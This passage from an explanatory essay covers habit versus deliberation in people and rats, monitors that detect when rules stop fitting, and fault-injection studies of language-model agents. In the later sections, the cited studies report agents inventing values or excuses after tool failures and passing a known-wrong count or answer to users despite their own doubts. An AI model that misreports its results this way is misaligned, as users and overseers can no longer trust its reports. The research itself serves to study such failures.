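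Mistakes are also much harder to detect than slips, according to Reason in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. Someone who turns the wrong handle can see that the action differs from what they intended, but someone who recalibrates the meter has done exactly what they intended, and only the needle's return to 1 shows that anything is wrong. A silent exception therefore tends to produce a mistake, which is the harder kind of error to notice.

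### A supervisor for competing habits

Reason's model describes the order in which people try things but explains little about how one response displaces another. Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed a mechanism in *Attention to Action*, a report that became a book chapter in 1986. In their account, people store familiar actions as *schemas*, and whatever a person sees or has just done activates the schemas that go with it. Schemas inhibit one another, and the most active one takes control of the action. This process, which they call contention scheduling, needs no conscious attention. A second mechanism, the supervisory attentional system, intervenes by making some schemas more active and others less so.

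Suppose the sight of a kettle activates "make tea" to 0.8 and "make coffee" to 0.5, so the person makes tea. If a guest has asked for coffee, the supervisory system adds 0.4 to "make coffee", raising it to 0.9, and the person makes coffee instead. If a telephone call then takes up the person's attention, the extra 0.4 disappears and the guest gets tea. On this account, deliberate control uses the same stored actions as habit and lasts only while the person is paying attention.

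Norman and Shallice thought that people need the supervisory system when a sequence of actions is new or poorly learned, when an action is critical or dangerous, and when they have to plan. The 1986 version of the list adds troubleshooting and holding back a strong habitual response. The gas tank controller's blocked outlet involves at least three of these: danger, troubleshooting and a habitual response that no longer works. Yet the case starts like an ordinary one, with high pressure and a valve to open. The list describes when supervision would be useful, but a person also needs a *monitor*, a process that checks whether the routine still fits the situation.

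Some of the evidence comes from patients with damage to the frontal lobes or the left temporoparietal region who make errors in everyday tasks. *Order and disorder in everyday action*, a survey of theories of action control, concentrates on these patients. Damage to a supervisory system that leaves contention scheduling intact would explain some of their errors. But the survey lists as an open issue whether people have several control systems at all, each able to direct action in different situations.

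### Devalued food and the arithmetic of habit

Experiments on rats provide a stricter test of whether an animal acts from habit or to get a particular outcome. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. They then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with illness. They put the rat back with the lever but deliver no food, so that it cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat presses less, it must be using what it knows about the outcome, whereas if it presses as before, it is acting from habit.

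Rats can act from routine or deliberation, depending on their training. Daw, Niv and Dayan review the findings in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). After moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food it delivers has been devalued, but after extensive training they keep pressing. If they have learned two actions for two different foods, however, they remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Going to the food tray, the last step before the food, also remains sensitive to devaluation, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker.

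Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation no matter how long they train. Rats with lesions in the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, are insensitive to it after only moderate training. Each type of control can evidently work without the other, which raises the question of how a healthy brain chooses between them.

Daw and colleagues explain the move from routine to deliberation using two systems that estimate how good an action is. A planner works through the consequences step by step, for example from pressing a lever to getting a food pellet to the pellet's current value. A habit system looks up a single stored number for the action, built up from past rewards, with no record of what those rewards were. The system with the less uncertain estimate controls behaviour. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the probability that taking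 action *a* in situation *s* will eventually lead to a reward. Each system has a range of possible values for this probability, with a mean and a variance.

- If Var<sub>plan</sub>(*s*, *a*) < Var<sub>habit</sub>(*s*, *a*), then *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Mean<sub>plan</sub>(*s*, *a*).
- Otherwise, *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Mean<sub>habit</sub>(*s*, *a*).

The animal then chooses each action with probability proportional to e<sup>β*Q*(*s*, *a*)</sup>, so a larger β makes it choose the action with the highest *Q*-value more consistently.

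In an example with invented numbers, a rat can press the lever or do something else worth 0.2, and β is 4. Devaluing the food lowers the planner's estimate for the lever from 0.8 to 0.1. It does not change the stored number, and we assume it does not change the variances either.

| Training and food | Planner's mean (variance) | Habit's mean (variance) | In control | Chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
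| Moderate, food wanted | 0.8 (0.010) | 0.6 (0.030) | Planner | 92% |
| Moderate, food devalued | 0.1 (0.010) | 0.6 (0.030) | Planner | 40% |
| Extensive, food wanted | 0.8 (0.008) | 0.8 (0.005) | Habit | 92% |
| Extensive, food devalued | 0.1 (0.008) | 0.8 (0.005) | Habit | 92% |

Early in training, the planner's estimates have lower variance because one new fact about the task immediately affects its estimates for every step, whereas the habit system passes information back one step at a time, which takes many trials. But each further step of planning adds some noise that training doesn't remove, so with enough practice at a simple task, the stored number becomes more reliable. When Daw and colleagues simulated this, they reproduced the pattern in the rats. Planning for the tray stays accurate because the tray is one step from the food, and a task with two actions and two foods spreads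 the experience too thinly for the stored numbers to become as reliable as planning.

This gives habit a rational basis, since an animal with limited time and an imperfect planner does well to use stored values where they are more accurate. It also shows why a well-practised habit is vulnerable to a silent exception. In the last row of the table, the planner gives the right answer, but the habit's variance is still low because the rat has experienced nothing that would raise it.

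According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of how the two kinds of control interact, extensively trained rats keep working for a devalued outcome only in tests where the outcome is not delivered. Drummond and Niv (2024), in a primer on these experiments, describe another test of whether an animal acts with the outcome in view. If it does, it should stop when the action no longer produces the outcome, as well as when it no longer wants the outcome. The blocked valve meets the first condition, because opening A no longer lowers the pressure. A person who watches the gauge after opening the valve can see the result of the action, which a rat in the devaluation test cannot.

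### Habits that people would not form

If extensive training makes rats insensitive to devaluation, it should do the same to people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported this effect in a study of 31 participants, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce it.

Two of the experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure, one in New York with 64 people and one in Amsterdam with 51. Participants pressed keys to earn chocolates or a salty snack, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it and went back to pressing the keys without earning anything. In New York, the one-day group had averaged about 1,900 presses in training and the three-day group about 8,600. Both groups pressed less for the food they were tired of, and the extra training made no detectable difference.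 The result was the same in Amsterdam, where the one-day group had averaged about 2,100 presses and the three-day group about 11,400.

The other three experiments used different tasks. In one, participants pressed a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock, with 6 practice trials for one group and 99 for the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode from one wrist, so pressing the pedal on that side was pointless. Another experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks, and the last had 43 people learn some responses over one day and others over three. For this last experiment and the two with snacks, de Wit and colleagues calculated that the data were about four times as likely if training length had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one. They warn against overinterpreting this moderate evidence.

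The failures do not show that people lack habits. Participants kept making some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, and three days may be too short to form a habit. A diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, ranging from 18 to 254. In another study, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. Tricomi's participants were also lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have interfered with their planning. The extra practice may have strengthened habits that healthy people in a quiet laboratory then overrode.

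That last explanation fits with Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), who reanalysed data on slips of action and concluded that cues activate habitual responses whatever a person's goals are. A person need not carry out an activated response. But *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that people whose behaviour looked habitual in an older test by de Wit's group knew about the outcomes, so that knowledge, rather than habit, could have been controlling what they did. There is therefore good evidence in rats, but little direct evidence in people, that practice by itself shifts control from planning to habit.

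### Do habits store values at all?

Some experiments on people support a division between stored values and planning. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted activity in the right prefrontal cortex and found that people planned less and relied more on stored values (*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*). But de Wit and colleagues point to two studies in which people who planned more in such tasks adjusted better to devaluation, while reliance on stored values was unrelated to how well people adjusted. If habits were stored values, the people who relied most on stored values should have adjusted worst.

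A habit may instead be only a tendency to repeat past actions. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises the psychologist Anne Collins's argument that much of human learning from rewards comes from two processes: a fast working memory of limited capacity, which takes account of whether an outcome was good, and a slower habit-like process, which does not. Together they can look like a system that stores values. Technology Networks' *Why Do We Keep Doing Things That Don't Feel Rewarding* reports that neuroscientists at University College London have since found a possible basis for such habits in mice. It is a second learning system that depends on dopamine and reinforces repeated actions regardless of their outcomes.

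Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Daw, fitted neural networks to a large dataset on how people learn from rewards. The successful models needed flexible memories of past events, which counts against the popular models in which people just update a single number after each reward. This is a problem for the 2005 rule as an account of people, because the rule compares the variance of the habit's value estimate with that of the planner's. If a habit contains no estimate of value, there is no variance to compare, and something else must determine whether the habit or the planner controls the action.

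Context may help move people from routine to deliberation. The review *Leveraging cognitive neuroscience for making and breaking real-world habits* (Buabang, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) still treats habits as a balance between a system driven by stimuli and one driven by goals. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly that balance can shift. Sixty people responded to targets on a screen by pressing one of four keys within 600 milliseconds. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions that participants had not been told about. Each person completed 6,720 trials over two days.

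On 15% of trials, participants chose between two targets, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the repeating blocks, the practised sequence led to the better target on half of these trials and to the worse one on the rest. Participants used the habit when it led to the better target and suppressed it when it did not, even with only a little over half a second to respond. The models that best explained their choices included a habit that strengthened with repetition and a separate adjustment for whether habit and goal agreed.

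Wagner and colleagues also raise a difficulty for any theory in which both systems always calculate an answer before one of them takes over. If the planner has to finish before its uncertainty is known, habits should be no faster than plans. They suggest that a person instead recognises the context and applies whatever mixture of habit and planning has worked in it before. (Daw and colleagues had mentioned another solution, in which the planner compares uncertainties at each step and stops when a further step would not be worth the effort.) Recognising the context is quick, but a person who relies on it will apply the usual habit to a silent exception, because a silent exception looks like the usual context. In Wagner's task, by contrast, the conflict was visible on the screen, and the participants knew which positions paid best.

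### Experts who recognise and adapt

The psychologist Gary Klein doubts that experts compare options much in difficult situations. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions they had made at fires. Most had recognised the kind of fire and known what to do, and did not recall weighing one course of action against another.

Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision*. Recognising a situation brings to mind a typical action and expectations about what should happen next. The expert imagines carrying out the action in the present circumstances. If it seems to work, the expert does it. If it nearly works, the expert adapts it, and if it cannot be made to work, the expert imagines the next most typical action instead. Imagining the result draws on knowledge of how fires and buildings behave, so it is a form of reasoning from facts, but it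 deals with one action at a time.

In the best-known of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house with what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, but it barely responded. The living room was too hot for a fire of that size, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant could not explain any of this but ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was in a basement that nobody had known about. The lieutenant's expectations about kitchen fires served as the monitor. The order to leave was a *holding action*, a safe and simple action that gains time, and the lieutenant could give it without first finding the right explanation.

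Such interviews have limits. The commanders described events from memory, may not have noticed quick comparisons they made, and were more likely to tell stories in which a hunch saved the crew than ones in which it was wrong. Still, it is hard to see how people could compare many options in the little time they have during a fire.

The accounts make different predictions about an experienced operator who has opened valve A and sees the pressure in the gas tank still rising. Reason's model predicts that the operator will try other familiar remedies, such as closing and reopening A, before thinking about where the gas is going. On Norman and Shallice's account, a distracted operator should be the most likely to keep returning to A. Daw and colleagues would expect more planning from an operator whose plant changes often, or who regularly chooses between valves for different purposes, than from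 one who has opened the same valve for twenty years. Klein would expect an operator who has dealt with blocked pipes before to recognise this one from how the gauge behaves, and to open valve B without listing alternatives.

Comparing experts with novices would help test Klein's prediction against Reason's. If Klein is right, the first remedy an expert thinks of should usually be a good one, and extra time should help novices more. If Reason is right that experts mostly run through their rules, they may take longer than novices to start reasoning about a new fault, because they have more rules to try. Both could be right about different faults, since recognition depends on having met something similar before. In some accidents, pilots have kept following a familiar procedure that did not fit the emergency.

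## How can a machine notice that its rules no longer fit?

Klein's lieutenant sensed that something was wrong with the kitchen fire but couldn't say what. To notice a problem, a machine that runs on compiled rules needs a monitor that someone has built or trained, and the monitor has to respond to an event the machine can detect. Designers mostly use four such events: the stored rules do not determine what to do, a result differs from the predicted one, an input looks unlike earlier inputs, or the expected consequences of an action look unacceptable. Some of these would reveal the debris in the gas tank's outlet, but not at the moment the controller opens valve A.

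### No rule applies, or several conflict

The simplest monitor checks whether the rules give exactly one answer. If no condition matches, or if two matching rules call for incompatible actions, the program can report an error or start to reason. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" came from this kind of check, and an impasse in the Soar architecture is similar. In the gas tank, the check detects the loose gauge cable. It also detects conflicts between rules. If the engineer adds a rule to shut A whenever the recovery vessel is full, sooner or later the vessel will be full while the pressure is high, and the new rule will conflict with the one for high pressure.

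The check misses the blocked outlet because one rule matches and nothing contradicts it. Broad rules make such misses more likely because a rule like "If the pressure is high, open A" matches in every emergency that raises the pressure. A plain neural policy never triggers the check because it gives exactly one output for each input.

### A result differs from the predicted one

To detect the debris, the controller must store the expected effect of opening A, a fall of 3 units in the first minute. The gas rises by 5 units instead, a difference that a gauge accurate to within one unit can measure. This prediction is part of what the engineer left out when compiling the rule, and the monitor restores it.

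A machine can use predictions to detect a fault whose cause nobody anticipated. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a collection of workshop papers, includes a simulated driver by Robert Bobrow and colleagues. Their program predicts how the car's speed and direction should change after each movement of the controls. At one intersection the car turns on a patch of ice, which the program has not classified as a hazard. With this monitoring off, the program treats the loss of grip as an ordinary steering error, turns the wheel further and hits the building on the far corner. With it on, the program suspends the route, steers in the direction the car is moving and brakes until it regains control. It misses the turn, stops safely and plans a new route. It also records ice as a hazard and drives around the next patch. This is only one demonstration in a simulator, but it shows that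 the program could respond safely before it had classified the ice.

The monitor covers only effects that somebody predicted and a sensor can report. If a faulty gauge shows the pressure falling by 3 units a minute while it is really rising, the reading will still match the prediction. The monitor also makes the comparison only after the action, which would be too late for MYCIN's cholera patient.

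### The input looks unfamiliar, or the policy is uncertain

A monitor can instead compare each input with past ones, without predicting what an action will do. Machine learning researchers call inputs *out-of-distribution* if they come from a different source than the training data. To detect them, a monitor may measure how far an input lies from the training examples, estimate how probable it is, or use the policy's uncertainty, for instance by checking whether several trained networks disagree.

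The situation is familiar when the controller opens valve A, because the gauge has shown high pressure with both valves shut on hundreds of ordinary days. A minute later, valve A is open and the pressure is rising. That combination is new, and a monitor that receives both facts can flag it. A monitor that receives only the current pressure can't flag anything until the reading leaves its usual range. If past readings never exceeded 90 units and the limit is 100, that leaves two minutes before the pressure gets there. Checking whether the networks disagree may not help either. Opening A was the right response to every high reading in training, so they will probably all produce that response.

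Estimating how probable an input is can also fail to reveal that it is unfamiliar. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that deep generative models can assign a higher likelihood to an unfamiliar dataset than to the data they were trained on. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. Vastly more sequences have about 60 heads, so the most likely sequence is not a typical one, and the same can be true of a machine's inputs.

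Better algorithms cannot remove every limitation of out-of-distribution detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend 2022 theoretical work by Fang and colleagues. In this theory, detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, will very probably come close to the best detector available. They derive a condition that any learnable case must satisfy and use it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

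Suppose a brewery and a refinery have identical records of normal pressure readings, all between 20 and 90. Exceptions produce readings above 90 at the refinery and between 60 and 80 at the brewery. An algorithm that learns only from the normal records will build the same detector for both plants. If the detector accepts readings between 60 and 80, it misses every exception at the brewery, but if it flags them, it raises constant false alarms at the refinery. More records of normal operation will not help, because they do not show what exceptions look like.

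Detectors can still be useful despite these results. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the earlier theory was highly pessimistic. They distinguish two kinds of learnability. In the uniform kind, one amount of data is enough for every case the theory covers, while in the non-uniform kind, the amount needed can vary between cases. Non-uniform learning is possible in several settings where uniform learning is not. However, a designer who doesn't know which case applies may not know how much data is enough. If unfamiliar inputs look the same as familiar ones, as the blocked valve does at first, a detector needs some further measurement.

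### The expected consequences look unacceptable

A monitor can also forecast what an action will lead to and compare the forecast with what people want. This can stop a bad action before it starts, even if the action would have gone exactly as predicted. With a few facts about cholera, such a monitor could have rejected MYCIN's advice.

The tank is a harder case because the monitor's forecast relies on the same false assumption as the rule, that A's outlet is clear. Suppose the limit is 100 units and the controller opens A at 80. The forecast after one minute is 77, so the monitor allows the action. After a minute the gauge reads 85, and a forecast based on the measured rise shows the tank reaching its limit in three minutes. The new forecast shows how urgent the exception is only because it uses a measurement in place of the false assumption.

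This monitor will also miss any consequence that its model leaves out. MYCIN's vocabulary had no term for death, so a monitor whose forecasts used only that vocabulary would not flag the cholera treatment.

### Anomalies and problems

All these checks can flag events that need no response. Loud music from next door is unexpected whether someone is revising for an exam or doing laundry, but it interferes only with the revision. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues give this example in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (2019). They call any difference between the expected and observed situations an *anomaly*, and an anomaly that requires a response a *problem*. Their work belongs to *goal-driven autonomy*, an approach in which a program looks for the cause of an anomaly and may give itself a new goal of removing that cause.

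In their formal definition, an anomaly is a problem if it restricts one of the agent's existing goals, meaning that no plan can achieve the goal without removing the anomaly. The agent must also have an explanation that traces the anomaly to a cause the agent did not intend. Suppose scale in valve A reduces its outflow from 8 to 7. The gas now falls by 2 units a minute instead of 3, which is an anomaly, but the pressure stays below the limit, so it is not a problem. If debris blocks the valve completely, whether there is a problem depends on how the program describes the anomaly. The rising pressure is a problem because no plan can keep the tank safe without stopping the rise, but the debris is not, because opening valve B keeps the tank safe without removing it.

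Kondrakunta and colleagues tested whether the distinction improves performance. In a simulated harbour, an underwater vehicle had to clear mines from two known areas before six ships passed through a shipping lane. Unexpected mines also lay inside and outside the lane. One program ignored all the unexpected mines, an "eager" one cleared every mine it found, and a selective one cleared only those in the lane. When time was short and there were many mines, the selective program got about two more ships through than the eager one.

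In a second simulation, the programs ran an institution with a budget of $4,000. Each new policy cost $25 and raised the institution's reputation by 5 points if the staff accepted it. If they objected, the program could pay to settle the dispute or ignore it and lose reputation. Ignoring an objection of intensity 34 lowered reputation by 0.34 points, while ignoring one of intensity 100 lowered it by 15. The eager program settled every dispute and was slightly ahead between about 50 and 120 policies, but it ran out of money at about 140 and its reputation began to fall. The selective program ignored objections weaker than 35, and its reputation rose for longer.

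However, the selective program had an advantage because the penalty for ignoring an objection also rose sharply at an intensity of 35. The researchers had effectively told the program which objections mattered. They had also written the explanation patterns by hand. If an anomaly matches no pattern, the program treats it as harmless and continues with its plan. This works for a mine outside the shipping lane, but the program would also ignore a dangerous anomaly that nobody had anticipated. A safer program would have a third category for anomalies it cannot explain.

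### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if exceptions are rare. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is an exception, and a monitor catches 95% of exceptions but also flags 2% of normal cases. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 exceptions, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5%. As a formula, if *p* is the share of cases that are exceptions, *c* the share of exceptions the monitor catches and *f* the share of normal cases it flags, then

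share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching all 100 exceptions would barely change the result, since only 4.8% of the monitor's alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the share of normal cases it flags would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%. Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm can help more. If the checks err independently, each at the original rates, the monitor will catch about 90 exceptions and flag about 40 normal cases, so 69% of its alarms will be real. The improvement will be smaller if both checks read the same faulty gauge, because they will often make the same mistake.

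An alarm can be useful even if it is usually false. In this example, an alarm raises the probability of an exception from 0.1% to 4.5%, which may justify a second look at the gauge but not shutting down the plant. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm a missed exception would do.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Researchers have tested how well language models notice exceptions by causing them on purpose. A language-model agent acts by calling *tools*, programs that search a database, book a flight or change a file, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In *fault injection*, a researcher makes a tool fail at a chosen point and records what the agent does.

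*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used 24 multi-step tasks from an established benchmark, with simulated environments such as a file system, a travel service and a trading platform. In each faulty trial, one tool call failed once and later calls worked normally. Three of the four fault types produced an error message because the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected a parameter as though someone had renamed it. The fourth was silent, meaning the call succeeded but returned a number that was off by 20% to 60%, a list with an item missing, or a field with the wrong value.

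Six models attempted each task twice under each of five conditions (the four faults and no fault), for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested an added instruction, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the agent never made the call that was supposed to fail. Another language model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also coded 92 trials by hand and agreed with that model on 85.9% of them.

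| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials overall, and results were nearly identical across the three types of error message, even though they call for different responses. The rate fell to 58.8% when agents received a plausible wrong value instead. They objected to only 26.8% of correct results, so they did detect some of the wrong values from the content. But that false alarm rate is high for a monitor. If 1 result in 1,000 were silently wrong, only about 1 objection in 460 would concern a real fault.

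Recovery is harder to measure because agents are inconsistent even when nothing goes wrong. When a model ran the same task twice without any fault, the two final states matched in just 63.3% of cases. Compared with that figure, the missing tool was the one fault that clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan warns that the measure covers changes to the environment and not what the agent tells the user, so wrong values may do more harm than their small effect in the table suggests. For example, an agent may misreport a bank balance but leave every file and booking correct.

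The six models formed three pairs, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a *reasoning* model, which can write out a chain of thought before it acts, and a model without that step. The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in noticing faults was clearest for Qwen and weakest for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so the calls never ran.

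The finding about noticing may partly reflect how Kraishan measured it. An agent that had doubts but did not express them counted as not noticing, and a reasoning model may settle some doubts before it writes its reply. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents repeated a corrupted result in their final answer. Two Qwen models repeated corrupted results less often when they reasoned first. For example, when a faulty program for running code returned slightly wrong numbers, the larger model repeated them 37.9% of the time without reasoning and 19.2% with it. Kraishan's results show that reasoning doesn't reliably make agents more observant, but three pairs of models are too few to show that it generally makes them less observant.

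For the extra 480 trials, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The rate of noticing rose by 0.6 percentage points in one model and 2.5 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. For plausible wrong values, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### Why a warning sometimes helps

Some earlier studies found that warnings did help. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models a calculator that returned wrong answers. A brief warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. But when asked only to accept or reject the calculator's answers, smaller models that received a warning also rejected many correct ones. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on tasks that could often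 be completed in more than one way. When a tool had a temporary silent fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks with an ordinary prompt and 43.25% with one that warned of faults.

Differences between the studies may explain why. Kraishan's agents had to notice a fault in the middle of a long task, while Sun's models judged a single sum that they could often work out themselves. Zhu's prompt listed what to look for, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and told the agent to stop and report if no approach would work. Many of Zhu's silent faults were also obvious, such as results that broke the laws of physics or contradicted themselves. A general instruction to check gives an agent much less help, especially if the wrong value is believable.

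Even with the warning, Zhu's agents recovered from about 81% of temporary explicit faults but about 28% of temporary silent ones. Kraishan compares this work with two other studies, which focused on recovery. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on examples of tool errors and how to recover from them, which raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) measured whether agents still completed their tasks despite timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changed parameters. Neither study separately measured whether agents noticed the faults, so the results do not show whether an agent that failed had missed the fault or had noticed it and responded badly.

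Other studies also found that agents handle explicit faults better than silent ones. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agents passed between 86% and 100% of tests with faults in running a tool, depending on the fault, but only 42% to 52% of those with faulty data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents usually reported a failure honestly when the tool's response made it explicit, and were much more likely to invent a value or an excuse when it did not. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), partial data led to invented answers in up to 38% of runs, but when the tool refused outright, the agent mostly admitted failure.

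It is less clear how common silent faults are outside the laboratory. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classified failures reported by developers of agent tools. About 71% were explicit errors, and 19% were wrong or malformed results that could go unnoticed. The true share of silent faults is probably higher, since people cannot report faults they do not notice.

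### Faults that nobody could see

An agent can miss a fault without being careless. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that in some fault-injection tests, the agent never receives information that contradicts the injected error. If a tool reports a hotel price of $140 instead of $100 and nothing else mentions the price, even a perfect reasoner would have no reason to suspect an error. Some of the 41% of wrong values that Kraishan's agents missed may have been of this kind.

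An agent can sometimes get the missing evidence by making another query. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies databases that ignore part of a request and return a plausible count. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 liver samples, 30 of them frozen. An agent asks for frozen liver samples but gets the name of the "frozen" filter slightly wrong, so the database ignores the filter and returns 120. The frozen and unfrozen samples must add up to the total, so a program can check the result by requesting the unfrozen samples too. If the database ignores that filter as well, it returns 120 again, and the two counts add up to 240 instead of 120. The program can therefore detect the error without having the correct count of frozen samples.

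This is a prediction check based on a fact about counting, and it raises no false alarms if the database applies its filters correctly. Checks based on learned expectations cover more kinds of result but are less certain. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) learns from past responses what a tool's results normally look like. Of the faults copied from real incidents, it caught 25 of the 30 that broke a pattern in structured data, such as a number or date, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text. It flagged 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, and some of those flags pointed to real errors.

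Dip and colleagues found that agents often acted the same way despite evidence of a fault. A second language model, shown the results of the extra queries, flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. The agents received these flags as advice and still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of flagged runs. They had not simply overlooked the warnings, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning from the check itself, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned that warning. Yang and colleagues similarly found agents that questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct value, but gave the user the wrong one. A system can therefore deliberate about an anomaly without changing its action.

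When Dip and colleagues combined the warning with a prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. Allowing that answer without evidence from the check changed almost nothing. The most reliable arrangement didn't leave the decision to the model. The program that ran the tool calls withheld any count that failed the check, and wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because users got no answer instead of a wrong one.

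### Do stronger models notice more?

Kraishan's six models were far from the strongest available in October 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models. In tests, stronger models had the same weakness, at least for some faults. Dip and colleagues also tested three GPT-5.6 models, which gave wrong counts in 70.2% of faulty runs without the check, compared with 74.0% for seven open models. Only extra queries could expose these faults, so the stronger models did not reliably make such queries on their own.

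Yang and colleagues used faults that an agent could often detect from its existing knowledge. They replaced the answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions. All four repeated the wrong answer about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the wrong answer in 33% to 40% of cases. Many facts change, so it is often sensible to trust a search result over memory, but some of these facts could not change. All 14 models in the main experiment could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered Albert II, a monkey, after reading corrupted search results.

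The effect of model size is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally repeated fewer corrupted results, though not with every tool. Among open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in completing ordinary tasks but only 5 in recovering from faults. Iannillo and colleagues found that faults reduced performance by about the same proportion in a model with 120 billion parameters as in one with 20 billion. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), stronger models deferred more to a neural network they could consult as a tool, even when they had better alternatives. A more capable agent has more knowledge to check a result against, but it still has to make the comparison and act on it.

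## When is it worth stopping to think?

A monitor can flag a possible problem, but the agent must still decide whether to stop and think about it. Thinking takes time, and the pressure in the gas tank keeps rising while someone works out why. If the routine action was right after all, the thinking has gained nothing. *Metareasoning* means deciding whether to think, about what and for how long. Researchers usually treat thinking as one more action, with its own benefits and drawbacks.

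### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out an influential version of this idea in 1991. Thinking does not itself lower the pressure in a tank or cure a patient, so any benefit has to come from a better choice of action afterwards. According to Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter of their book, the value of a computation *S* is

V(*S*) = U([*S*]) − U(α).

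Here α is the action the agent would take without further thought. U(α) is its expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. U([*S*]) is the expected utility of the agent's position after the computation, including the effect of the time it took. If the agent acts as soon as it finishes thinking, the lost time can appear as a separate term:

value of thinking = expected utility of the action after thinking − expected utility of the action now − cost of delay.

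Thinking is therefore a waste if no result could change what the agent does. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines a similar measure based on how the computation is likely to change the agent's beliefs about the world.

Suppose a routine action is worth 10 in a normal case and −50 in an exceptional one. Thinking first lowers the value of the outcome by 2. In 80% of exceptional cases, it leads the agent to a safe action worth 0, and in the other 20% the agent still takes the routine action. If the probability of an exception is *p*, acting at once is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p*. Thinking first is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 2, because only a fifth of the expected loss of 50*p* remains. The difference is 40*p* − 2, so thinking first is better only if *p* is above 5%.

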